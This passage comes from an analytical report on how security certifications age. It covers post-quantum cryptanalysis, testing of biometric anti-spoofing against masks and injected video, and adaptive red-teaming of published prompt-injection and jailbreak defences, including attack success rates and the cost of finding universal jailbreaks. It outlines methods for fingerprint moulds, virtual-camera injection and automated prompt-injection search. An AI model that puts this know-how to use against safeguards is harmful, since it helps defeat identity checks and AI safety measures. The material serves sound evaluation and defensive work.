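The new attack does better in the last row, where neither attack is remotely practical, and far worse in the first. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 in all their versions. They reach higher security levels by combining more components of that size, so using a stronger version of either standard doesn't bring *n* closer to the sizes at which the new attack would do better.

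CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but cannot tell whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support. It also wants designers to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly.

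On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in the standards. It urged organisations to move away from older encryption faster and called for a reassessment of how long that encryption will remain adequate.

### What made so fast a reassessment possible

Anthropic gave the results to several panel members on 16 November, so they had two weeks to review them, which is more time than the publication dates suggest. That is still very short compared with the months that a Common Criteria evaluation can take, and the panel called its statement an initial assessment.

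The assessment was easier because ML-KEM's specification is public and exact, so anyone can put its numbers into the formula for a new attack. By contrast, somebody has to obtain a chip and measure it to find out whether it has the EUCLEAK flaw. Users of ML-KEM also know that they use it, whereas Estonia had no easy way to learn which version of Infineon's library was in its cards.

AI sped up the checking as well as the discovery. The panel used AI models to optimize the attack and then estimate its cost. Anthropic had also published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The AES attack had no such proof, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking a result that the model had produced in a week.

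The large margin probably mattered most. When an attack requires more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of a trillion without changing the conclusion. If the number had been near the level the standards are supposed to withstand, the experts would have had to settle every detail of the calculation, and might have disagreed for months.

The quick verdict applies to the mathematics of the two standards, not to the products that use them. Infineon's implementation of ECDSA leaked keys even though the standard was sound. The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had earlier found in several major cryptographic libraries were all programming errors, not faults in the algorithms. To find out whether a chip runs ML-KEM safely, a certifier still needs a laboratory to attack the chip.

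CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence if outsiders know how hard the attackers tried. Anthropic reported, for example, that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. If such a report included the model, the hours and the budget, it would work like a dated test result that somebody could renew whenever a stronger model appears.

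None of this is possible when the discovery stays secret. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement the next day seems to cover only the published lattice work.

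The secrecy is reasonable because details would help attackers before anyone could replace the affected systems. But it leaves certificate holders in much the same position as Estonia in the summer of 2017, knowing that something is wrong with somebody's cryptography but unable to check whether it is theirs.

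## Certifying that face and fingerprint systems detect fakes

A system that identifies people by face or fingerprint has to decide whether a sample matches the right person and whether the sample comes from a real person in front of the sensor. Attackers can defeat the second check in two ways.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something false to the sensor, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on a phone. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) describes how to copy a fingerprint without its owner's help. The attacker lifts the print from a glass with iron powder and tape, scans it, cleans up the image and etches the ridges into a circuit board, which serves as a mould. A custom silicone face mask costs more than $3,000. Makeup is cheaper, and it is harder to detect because the wearer is alive and honest users wear makeup too.

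In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system behind it. For example, the attacker installs a virtual camera, a program that the face-checking software treats as a webcam, and uses it to play an AI-generated video of the victim. Laboratories have had an international standard for testing against presentation attacks since 2017, but they have none for injection attacks.

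### How laboratories test for presentation attacks

The test method is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its current edition, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), groups fakes by how they are made. Fake fingerprints made in the same way from the same material count as one attack type, even if each copies a different finger. Testers present many fakes of each type, mix in real faces or fingers, and calculate error rates.

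| Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks of one type that the detector takes for a real person |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of real people's presentations that the detector takes for attacks |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of attacks of one type that the whole system accepts as the victim |

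The rate at which a detector rejects real people matters because a detector that rejects everybody stops every attack. Buyers often can't see this rate. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta biometrics lab busy with 5 PAD tests, 1 for accuracy*, the US testing laboratory iBeta puts it in final reports that the public doesn't get.

Testers have to rate each attack type separately, and ISO/IEC gives an example of why. Two systems each face ten attack types, 100 times per type. The first detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, or 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each type. The first has the higher average but is less secure, because anyone who learns about the tenth type can get in every time.

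### Who sets the pass mark

iBeta's guide for customers, *PAD Testing* (2022), explains that the laboratory's test can't make a product "ISO certified", because the ISO standard sets no limit that a product must meet. NIST, which oversees the accreditation of such laboratories in the US, forbids iBeta and its customers from claiming ISO certification. They may say only that a product conforms to or complies with the standard.

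The levels also come from outside the standard. In Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*, an iBeta manager explained that the company had based them on a scheme by the researcher Stephanie Schuckers, although iBeta's guide credits the standard with two of the levels.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes alternatives to passwords, issues certificates for these systems. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and FIDO decides whether it passes. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two programmes, one for components such as a phone's fingerprint reader and one for remote face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The table compares FIDO's pass marks with those in iBeta's 2022 guide for tests of the fake detector alone.

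| Test | Attack types | What the testers may use | Highest success rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | 6 | Up to $30 of material per type, such as photos and paper masks | 0% |
| iBeta Level 2 | 5 | Up to $300 per type, such as latex or resin masks | 1% |
| FIDO component, Level 1 | 14 | Six simple types and eight that need more skill | 15% for each type |
| FIDO component, Level 2 | 14 | The same | 7% for each type |
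| FIDO remote face verification | 14 | The same | 7% for each type and under 4% overall |

FIDO has changed its pass mark more than once. A product fooled by 10% of the masks of one type would have failed under the 2020 rules, which set the limit at 7%, but since 2021 it could have passed at Level 1.

A limit of 7% is fairly generous to attackers. FIDO permits remote face systems to allow up to five tries. If each try with a particular mask succeeds 7% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker gets in within five tries with probability 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. FIDO expects products to do better than the limit, because a company that aimed for exactly 7% would often fail the test by chance.

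### What 750 failed attacks prove

*Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2025) reports iBeta's test of a face-recognition device made by Iris ID. The testers had up to 24 hours for each of five attack types. They tried each type 150 times, with one presentation by a real person for every three fakes. None of the 750 attacks worked.

A run of failed attacks can rule out high success rates, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

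| Failed attacks, with no successes | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 150 (one type in the Iris ID test) | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 750 (all five types together) | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 0.4% applies only to an attacker who uses the five types equally often. A real attacker would choose whichever worked best, so the relevant limit is 2%.

Even 2% is probably too low, because the attempts weren't fully independent. iBeta's guide gives ten test subjects for a test of this size, or 15 tries per person for each attack type. If a mask of one person's face fails the first time, it will probably fail the next 14 times as well. If all 15 tries with each person always had the same result, the laboratory would have made only ten independent trials per type, and the limit would rise to 26%. The correct limit is somewhere between 2% and 26%, and narrowing that range requires knowing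 how much results varied between people and between copies of the same fake.

Repeat tests weaken the evidence a little more. According to *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored Biometric Update article from June 2025, a company may retry twice after failing the preliminary review and once after failing the test itself. A retry is useful if the company fixes the product first, but otherwise it only gives the same product another chance to pass by luck. The Iris ID letter doesn't show whether the device passed on the first attempt.

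It doesn't name the five attack types either, so a buyer can't tell which fakes the 2% limit covers. BixeLab, another laboratory, gave more detail in a 2023 report on a product that used FaceTec software. It listed a separate result for each attack type, such as a passport-style photograph on matte paper.

### Fakes that nobody has tried

These limits apply to future attacks only if attackers use the same types of fake as the testers. ISO/IEC doubts that anyone can choose a representative set of fakes. The age, thickness, moisture and mixture of a material can all affect whether a fake finger works, so existing materials alone allow tens of thousands of types. A proper statistical test would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results wouldn't apply to new materials.

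For a rough estimate, suppose a laboratory picked five types at random from all possible ones and none of them worked. By the same formula, up to 45% of all types could still work, or up to 19% if the laboratory tested FIDO's 14 types. In practice, laboratories pick types that they expect to work against the product. Their results are therefore better evidence than a random sample would be, but only about kinds of attack that they already know.

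An adaptive attacker can buy the product and try new materials at home until one works. The certified error rate for latex masks can still be accurate even though the attacker gets in with another material.

The best evidence that passing one set of attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to harder ones comes from iBeta's Level 3 test, introduced in June 2025, which allows testers more time and money. They use hyper-realistic masks, adjust the lighting to suit each attack, and use artist-made pieces that imitate the movements a system asks for. Only companies that have completed Levels 1 and 2 can take the test. In January 2026 iBeta announced that the identity company Yoti was the first to pass, while "several companies" were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. iBeta described those companies as "trying their best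 to get through", which suggests that some were poorly prepared for better masks despite passing Level 2, though others may just not have finished.

### Attacks that bypass the camera

An attacker who injects data doesn't need a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor, so it excludes injection. A product can therefore get a perfect result under the standard and still accept any video sent through a virtual camera.

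FIDO's certificate for remote face verification doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't require anyone to attempt an injection. The company must document its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks that the documentation meets the requirement. FIDO says future versions may include penetration testing.

Kévin Carta, director of the laboratory CLR Labs, explains in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best systems can easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, and that this encourages attackers to bypass the camera.

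Injection also suits AI-enabled attackers because software can do all of it. A person has to hold up a mask for every attempt, but a program can repeat an injection as often as the system allows. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics make this distinction in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Suppose an injected video works once in 100 tries, and a program makes five tries on each of 1,000 accounts. It would get into about 49 of them. An attacker using masks would need 1,000 different ones and would have to stand in front of a camera up to 5,000 times. AI can make the videos from photos the victims have posted online.

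How often criminals do this is harder to say. The same article includes a forecast of more than four billion injection attacks by 2028, but the figure comes from a market report that Biometric Update publishes with the research firm Goode Intelligence, and it doesn't distinguish successful attacks from blocked ones. The industry's favourite example is a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong, which an iBeta manager calls a turning point. The criminals deceived an employee on a video call, so the case shows how convincing such fakes have become, but it doesn't show that anyone has beaten a tested face-recognition product.

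### The first tests for injection

The first formal specification for testing against injection attacks is CEN/TS 18099. The European standards body CEN published it in November 2024, according to *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a page from the standards shop iTeh. CEN initially limited the specification's validity to three years. After two years, or about now, CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European Standard.

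The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one. Its first working draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), divides injection into two steps. The attacker needs a way in, such as a virtual camera or a program that intercepts the real camera's picture, and a fake good enough to pass as the victim. Evaluators test both, and the draft sets minimum amounts of work for each level.

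| Level | Kinds of fake | Ways of injecting them | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | The developer's own declaration, or two to three days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At the Basic level nobody has to inject anything, so a buyer should treat it as a statement about the product's design.

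At the higher levels, evaluators look for an attack that gets through once and repeat it to confirm that it works, rather than calculating the share of attacks that succeed, as in the tests with masks and photos. They then score its attack potential much as Common Criteria evaluators do, ignoring attacks that need more effort than the level covers. This makes sense for attacks that a program can repeat. Evaluators must also measure how many real people the system rejects.

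The draft recommends defences against both steps. Software can look for virtual cameras or signs of tampering with the phone. It can also ask the user to perform an unpredictable sequence of movements, such as turning left and then right. If the system picks at random from 100 sequences, a prepared video has only a 1% chance of matching. That forces the attacker to generate the fake live, and according to the draft, live fakes usually contain many visible defects. This defence therefore depends partly on live fakes remaining worse than prepared ones, which may change as AI improves.

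iBeta began testing to the European specification in June 2026. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, its staff describe Level 2 attacks as ones that use virtual webcams or emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. At Level 3 they alter the Android operating system itself to replace the camera's video. David Yambay, the laboratory's standards expert, thinks the scoring makes the method "a little bit future proof", since evaluators can lower an attack's score as technology makes it easier. A product that has already passed still keeps its old result until somebody tests it again.

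The international standard is due to be published in 2027, according to the same article. In June 2026 the project's official page, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, still listed it as a working draft, so the levels in the table may change. ISO and IEC have also approved work on a separate standard for testing deepfake detectors, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*.

According to the European experts, ETSI 119 461, a standard for remote identity checks, makes injection testing compulsory. Yambay says many vendors are considering the CEN test because Europe is moving towards a deadline for it.

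### The case for testing anyway

The industry argues that these tests keep weak products off the market, and the arithmetic supports this. If one in 20 paper masks fools a product, its chance of blocking all 150 independent tries is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 2,200. It would almost certainly fail iBeta's Level 1, even with a retry. A bank that insists on a test letter is therefore unlikely to buy a system that an unskilled attacker with a printer can fool.

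Competition also seems to raise the standard. iBeta says it created Level 3 because clients asked for a harder test. Biometric Update's *iBeta confirms Level 2 PAD compliance for HID, FPT IS, TransUnion* reports that face-recognition cameras from HID, a maker of identity equipment, stopped all 750 attacks at Level 2. It also reports HID's argument that more sophisticated attacks had become common and were pushing the industry towards stricter tests. Both companies profit from this view, since iBeta sells the tests and HID advertises its results. But Carta's observation that attackers now avoid the camera also supports this view, because they would have little reason to avoid it if simple fakes still worked.

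The tests are much less useful for choosing between good products. Two systems that each stopped 750 attacks may differ greatly in how well they detect a new mask, and ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may be unable to reproduce an error rate. For a product used remotely, a buyer should also ask for an injection test at the Substantial level or higher.

### How long the results last

The Iris ID letter has no expiry date, but it applies only to one device running version 2.5.3 of the company's detection software. Five months earlier, iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) reported no successes in 900 simpler attacks on version 2.4.2. A customer who reads both letters might assume that the current software has passed both tests, when each version has passed only one. According to ISO/IEC, even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.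 iBeta stresses that its letters don't cover updates, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*.

The Swiss research institute Idiap handles old results better. Its public list, *Attestation Letters*, marks two letters from February 2022 as superseded by a May 2025 evaluation of newer software. Buyers can therefore see which result to use, though more than three years passed between the evaluations.

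Under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), a certificate for remote face verification lasts three years, after which the company has a six-month grace period to complete a new certification. The policy gives no expiry date for component certificates.

Several events can lead to a new test before then:

- If the company changes the hardware or the sensor, it needs either a new certification or a smaller "delta" certification that covers the change.
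- If somebody finds a software vulnerability in a remote face system, or the company releases a significant update, the company must analyse the effect and FIDO decides whether a new test is necessary.
- If FIDO suspends a certificate, the company has 180 days to put things right before FIDO may revoke it. FIDO doesn't announce suspensions, but it removes the product from its public list.

When a component's software changes, the laboratory can sometimes run the new version on data from the earlier test. This is quick and cheap, but the old data can't contain any attack invented since that test.

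A new type of fake doesn't automatically lead to a retest. It would presumably count as a vulnerability once someone showed it worked on a particular remote face system. FIDO can also replace its requirements immediately in response to a widespread threat, but the replacement applies to new and delta certifications, and certified products keep their certificates.

FIDO added deepfake videos to its presentation tests in August 2023, with version 3.1 of the requirements. A component certified before then may never have been tested against them, and its certificate has no expiry date that would force a new test. Each certificate lists the version of the requirements that the laboratory used, so buyers can check.

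## Published language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

An attack on a language model is usually just text, so an attacker can type it from anywhere, read the reply and try again. How much a test shows about a defence therefore depends heavily on whether the testers could learn from their failed attacks.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon.

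In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. The model may then follow those instructions and, for example, send the user's files to a stranger.

A typical paper on a new defence tests the defended model against a public collection of known attacks and reports the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack worked. A low rate counts in the defence's favour. Like a security certificate, the result describes how secure the system was when it was tested. The attacks are usually older than the defence, so its designers could prepare for them.

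### Twelve defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing and tuning a method for each. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the USENIX Security conference published the paper in 2026.

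Three of the defences added wording to the model's instructions, and three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four used a separate detector to screen text, and two relied on keeping a secret from the attacker.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The search program used against most of the prompt-injection defences could make up to 800 queries per case. When it attacked a detector, it also received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it would take to break, so they assumed that attackers had plenty.

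The table shows some of their results on AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent does office work, handles messages or plans travel while an attacker tries to hijack it.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
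| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing a defence only with that attack on that model would have given a perfect result whatever the defence did.

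The fixed column shows results for a single attack template, while the adaptive column counts a success if any of up to 800 queries works, so some of the increase comes from trying more often. But when the search program succeeded, it usually did so quickly, with a median of 13 to 110 queries depending on the model and defence.

This pattern is older than language models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper, examined nine image-classifier defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and got past seven of them.

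### What the human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote prompt injections by hand and watched how the agent responded. They didn't know which agents had a defence.

Human contestants and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. In each case at least one contestant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of cases. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each case and the program had only one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, one did better than the program, with 75%, and two did worse.

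The contest also shows that a defence can fail and still make attacks harder. The share of submissions that succeeded against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of nine. But on one version of GPT-5, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON, at 2.4% compared with 1.9%. Each figure covers a single task, and different people may have attacked the defended and undefended versions, so small differences mean little.

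### Which defences held up better

PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. A detector that blocks more attacks by also blocking legitimate tasks has the same problem as a face-recognition system that rejects real people.

GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models, whichever defence it had. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have overcome it too, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

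They left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before reading anything an outsider could have written. Hidden instructions can't then change the plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen cases. This protects better than a detector, but it suits only tasks the agent can plan in advance. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

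### How much attackers learn from failure

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how an attacker's results changed between its first attempt and its fifteenth. It used three models, each as both attacker and defender, in 21 scenarios such as guarding a password or judging a research paper. The attacker remembered earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each time, as it would if somebody kept opening new chats.

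| Defender | Attacker succeeded in the first round | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract on the conference's website gives slightly higher final rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Persistence alone could explain much of this. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, not far below the figure for Gemini. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment on three scenarios, in which attackers that remembered their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none.

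In another experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could also remember earlier rounds. A company that links repeated attempts by the same user has an advantage that the main benchmark leaves out.

Success rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped because of the computing required. An attacker who kept going would probably succeed more often than the table shows. The rates for individual scenarios are less certain, since most pairs of models were matched only five times in each, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack.

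Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the other two. Attacks that broke last year's model may therefore be a poor test of this year's.

Testing a model only against a collection of known attacks can give a misleading picture of its security. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes tests that a US government centre within NIST ran with the UK AI Security Institute in January 2025. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time. When the testers developed attacks for the new model, the success rate rose to 81%.

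### Vassilev's argument that no set of guardrails is complete

These experiments leave open whether a better defence could stop every attack. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues mathematically that no defence can. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the work in May 2026.

The argument has three premises. Prompts are strings of symbols, and everything an AI system does is computation. The guardrails act as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text.

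The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*".
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then go through all the unacceptable prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
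4. This program would have to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough *n*, its total length would be less than *n*. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction.

So no checker can verify every true statement about unacceptable prompts. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails.

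The last step is much weaker than the theorem. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. Vassilev defines unacceptable prompts as those the policy blocks. A filter that refused everything would also resist every attack, although nobody would use it. The proof therefore doesn't show that every useful set of guardrails has a gap.

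The conclusion may still be true. Nasr and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for it, and nobody can test every prompt, because there are 26¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁴¹, strings of just 100 lower-case letters.

Even if every system has a gap, that tells a buyer little about how secure a particular system is. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to break a system. It also doesn't estimate how much effort an attack would take or how often the system would fail, so it applies equally to a model that a novice can jailbreak in five minutes and to one that has withstood experts for years.

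In its announcement, NIST presents the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security. It recommends constant red-teaming, regular guardrail updates, and preparations to limit the damage from successful attacks. Vassilev says the aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This would be good advice even without the theorem, and a laboratory can measure progress towards that aim, unlike progress towards perfect security.

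### Robustness certificates that don't expire

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, called a robustness certificate, that no sufficiently small change to a particular input will change a model's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to produce one in *Position*, a paper on why such certificates don't yet amount to security.

In the most flexible method, randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and lets the model classify them all. The most common answer wins. If it wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the result. The certified distance is

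*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where σ is the amount of noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the votes, *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the bell curve.

If σ is 0.5, the winner has 99% of the votes and the runner-up has 1%, then *r* is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1, this *r* covers a change of about 0.003 in every value. It also covers changing a single value from 0 to 1, but not changing two values that much.

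Within that distance, the guarantee holds whatever attack method or computer the attacker uses, because no change that small can succeed, apart from a small, known chance that the random sampling misjudged the votes. The certificate stays valid as long as the model doesn't change. This is a much stronger guarantee than a Common Criteria laboratory can give, but it covers much less. Cullen and colleagues note that such certificates are unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates the image.

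The certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered a picture so that the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the system may certify the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which would receive a certificate for every input but be useless.

They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn which changes cannot succeed and can search among the others. They also worry that companies will drop other protections because of the word "guarantee". Dropping them would be a mistake, but these concerns are reasons to describe the certificates accurately and keep them from attackers, not to stop using them.

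It is hard to see how anyone could apply this approach to jailbreaks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a different paper that criticises research on attacks against language models, explains why. Someone altering a picture of a cat has to keep it looking like a cat, so it makes sense to limit the size of the change. A jailbreaker has no original text to preserve and can write anything. A proof would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has one.

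Researchers could study a smaller problem, such as attacks that add a few words to a fixed request. Rando and colleagues favour such well-defined problems because researchers can measure progress on them. A proof for such a problem might remain valid for years, but a real attacker could get around it by rewriting the request.

### Do researchers overstate what attackers can do?

Researchers often have advantages that criminals lack. In a white-box attack, for example, the attacker can see everything inside the model and its defences. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls resistance to such attacks too high a standard in many situations. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar objection, citing earlier work whose authors could find no real attacker who used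 the calculations common in research papers.

This objection is valid for some experiments but explains only part of Nasr and colleagues' results. Several of their automated attacks used scores or probabilities that a commercial service might hide. The contestants had no such scores and still broke every defence they faced. Keeping the defence secret didn't help much either. With Llama 3.3, attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with 95% for those who knew exactly how it worked.

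Attacks can also cost little. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as jailbreaks that work for at least 75% of the harmful questions in a subject area. They tried 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public techniques on each model.

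| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Only a lower limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Only a lower limit |

The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so someone starting from nothing would pay more. But neither Grok nor Gemini would have stopped a moderately determined attacker. An expert who chose the combinations by hand found far more jailbreaks, with 385 out of 500 working on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

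The objection is more convincing for Claude and GPT, which resisted the expert's 500 combinations as well. Even so, zero successes in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, by the same formula as for the face masks. Timm and colleagues' techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 could still work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind that broke the 12 published defences.

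Operators of a live service can also notice repeated attempts and close the account. Anthropic, for example, monitors its safeguards against weapons misuse after testing them. An attacker who needs 250 attempts will find it much harder to succeed if the company notices after 20. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites the risk of detection, along with the price of queries, as a reason to limit the number of attempts in a test. But monitoring does not stop anyone from practising on a private copy of an openly available defence.

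AI also weakens the objection by making it increasingly possible to pay for an expert attacker's skill. Nasr and colleagues' search program used a commercial language model to write its attacks.

### What a laboratory should report

A later reader needs to know how hard the attackers tried, because "no attack succeeded" could describe an afternoon with a public list of prompts or six months of work by specialists. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting the limit on replies, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping each one. It also recommends repeating the original request, unchanged, as many times as the attacker could try, because models sometimes comply when asked again.

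The report should also name the model that wrote the attacks, because 800 queries by a stronger model are a harder test than 800 by the one Nasr and colleagues used.

Some newer papers already do part of this. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports results for both fixed and adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per case, and extends one test to 500 attempts to check whether the attacks' low success rate was due only to the limit on attempts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) names the defence its researchers lacked the resources to attack adaptively. Without that statement, readers might assume the defence had withstood adaptive attacks.

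Attackers' access to a defence can change after the test. If a laboratory reports separate results for attackers who knew the design and attackers who didn't, a buyer can switch to the result for those who knew it when the design leaks. The report must also identify the exact version of the model and its filters. According to Rando and colleagues, companies often update models without announcing it, so nobody can tell whether an old result still applies.

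The hardest thing to report is how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a rough answer. The laboratory sorts its successful attacks into kinds, then divides the number of kinds it has seen only once by the total number of successful attacks. The result estimates the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind.

Suppose testers record 200 successful attacks, and 20 of them are the only examples of their kind. The chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is then about 10%. If only two are the only examples of their kind, the chance is about 1%, and the testers have probably seen most of what attackers like them would find. These estimates depend on how finely the laboratory divides attacks into kinds.

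The estimate applies only to attackers like those tested. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, but people broke the cases it couldn't, so the defences still had weaknesses that the program hadn't found. A laboratory should therefore give separate figures for people and for each automated method. When a stronger model comes out, the laboratory could repeat the test with the same budget and that model as the attacker. If new kinds of attack start to appear, the old result is out of date.

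## Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse, tested and then monitored

In May 2025 Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards to stop people from getting harmful help from it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company thought the safeguards were good enough, how long attackers had needed to get past them, and what would make the company reconsider.

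Anthropic wrote the standard, organised the tests and decided that it had passed. Carnahan and Phelps would call this a supplier's declaration of conformity. It isn't a certificate like the one for Infineon's chips, which went through a standard-setter, a laboratory and a government certifier.

### The standard and the threat

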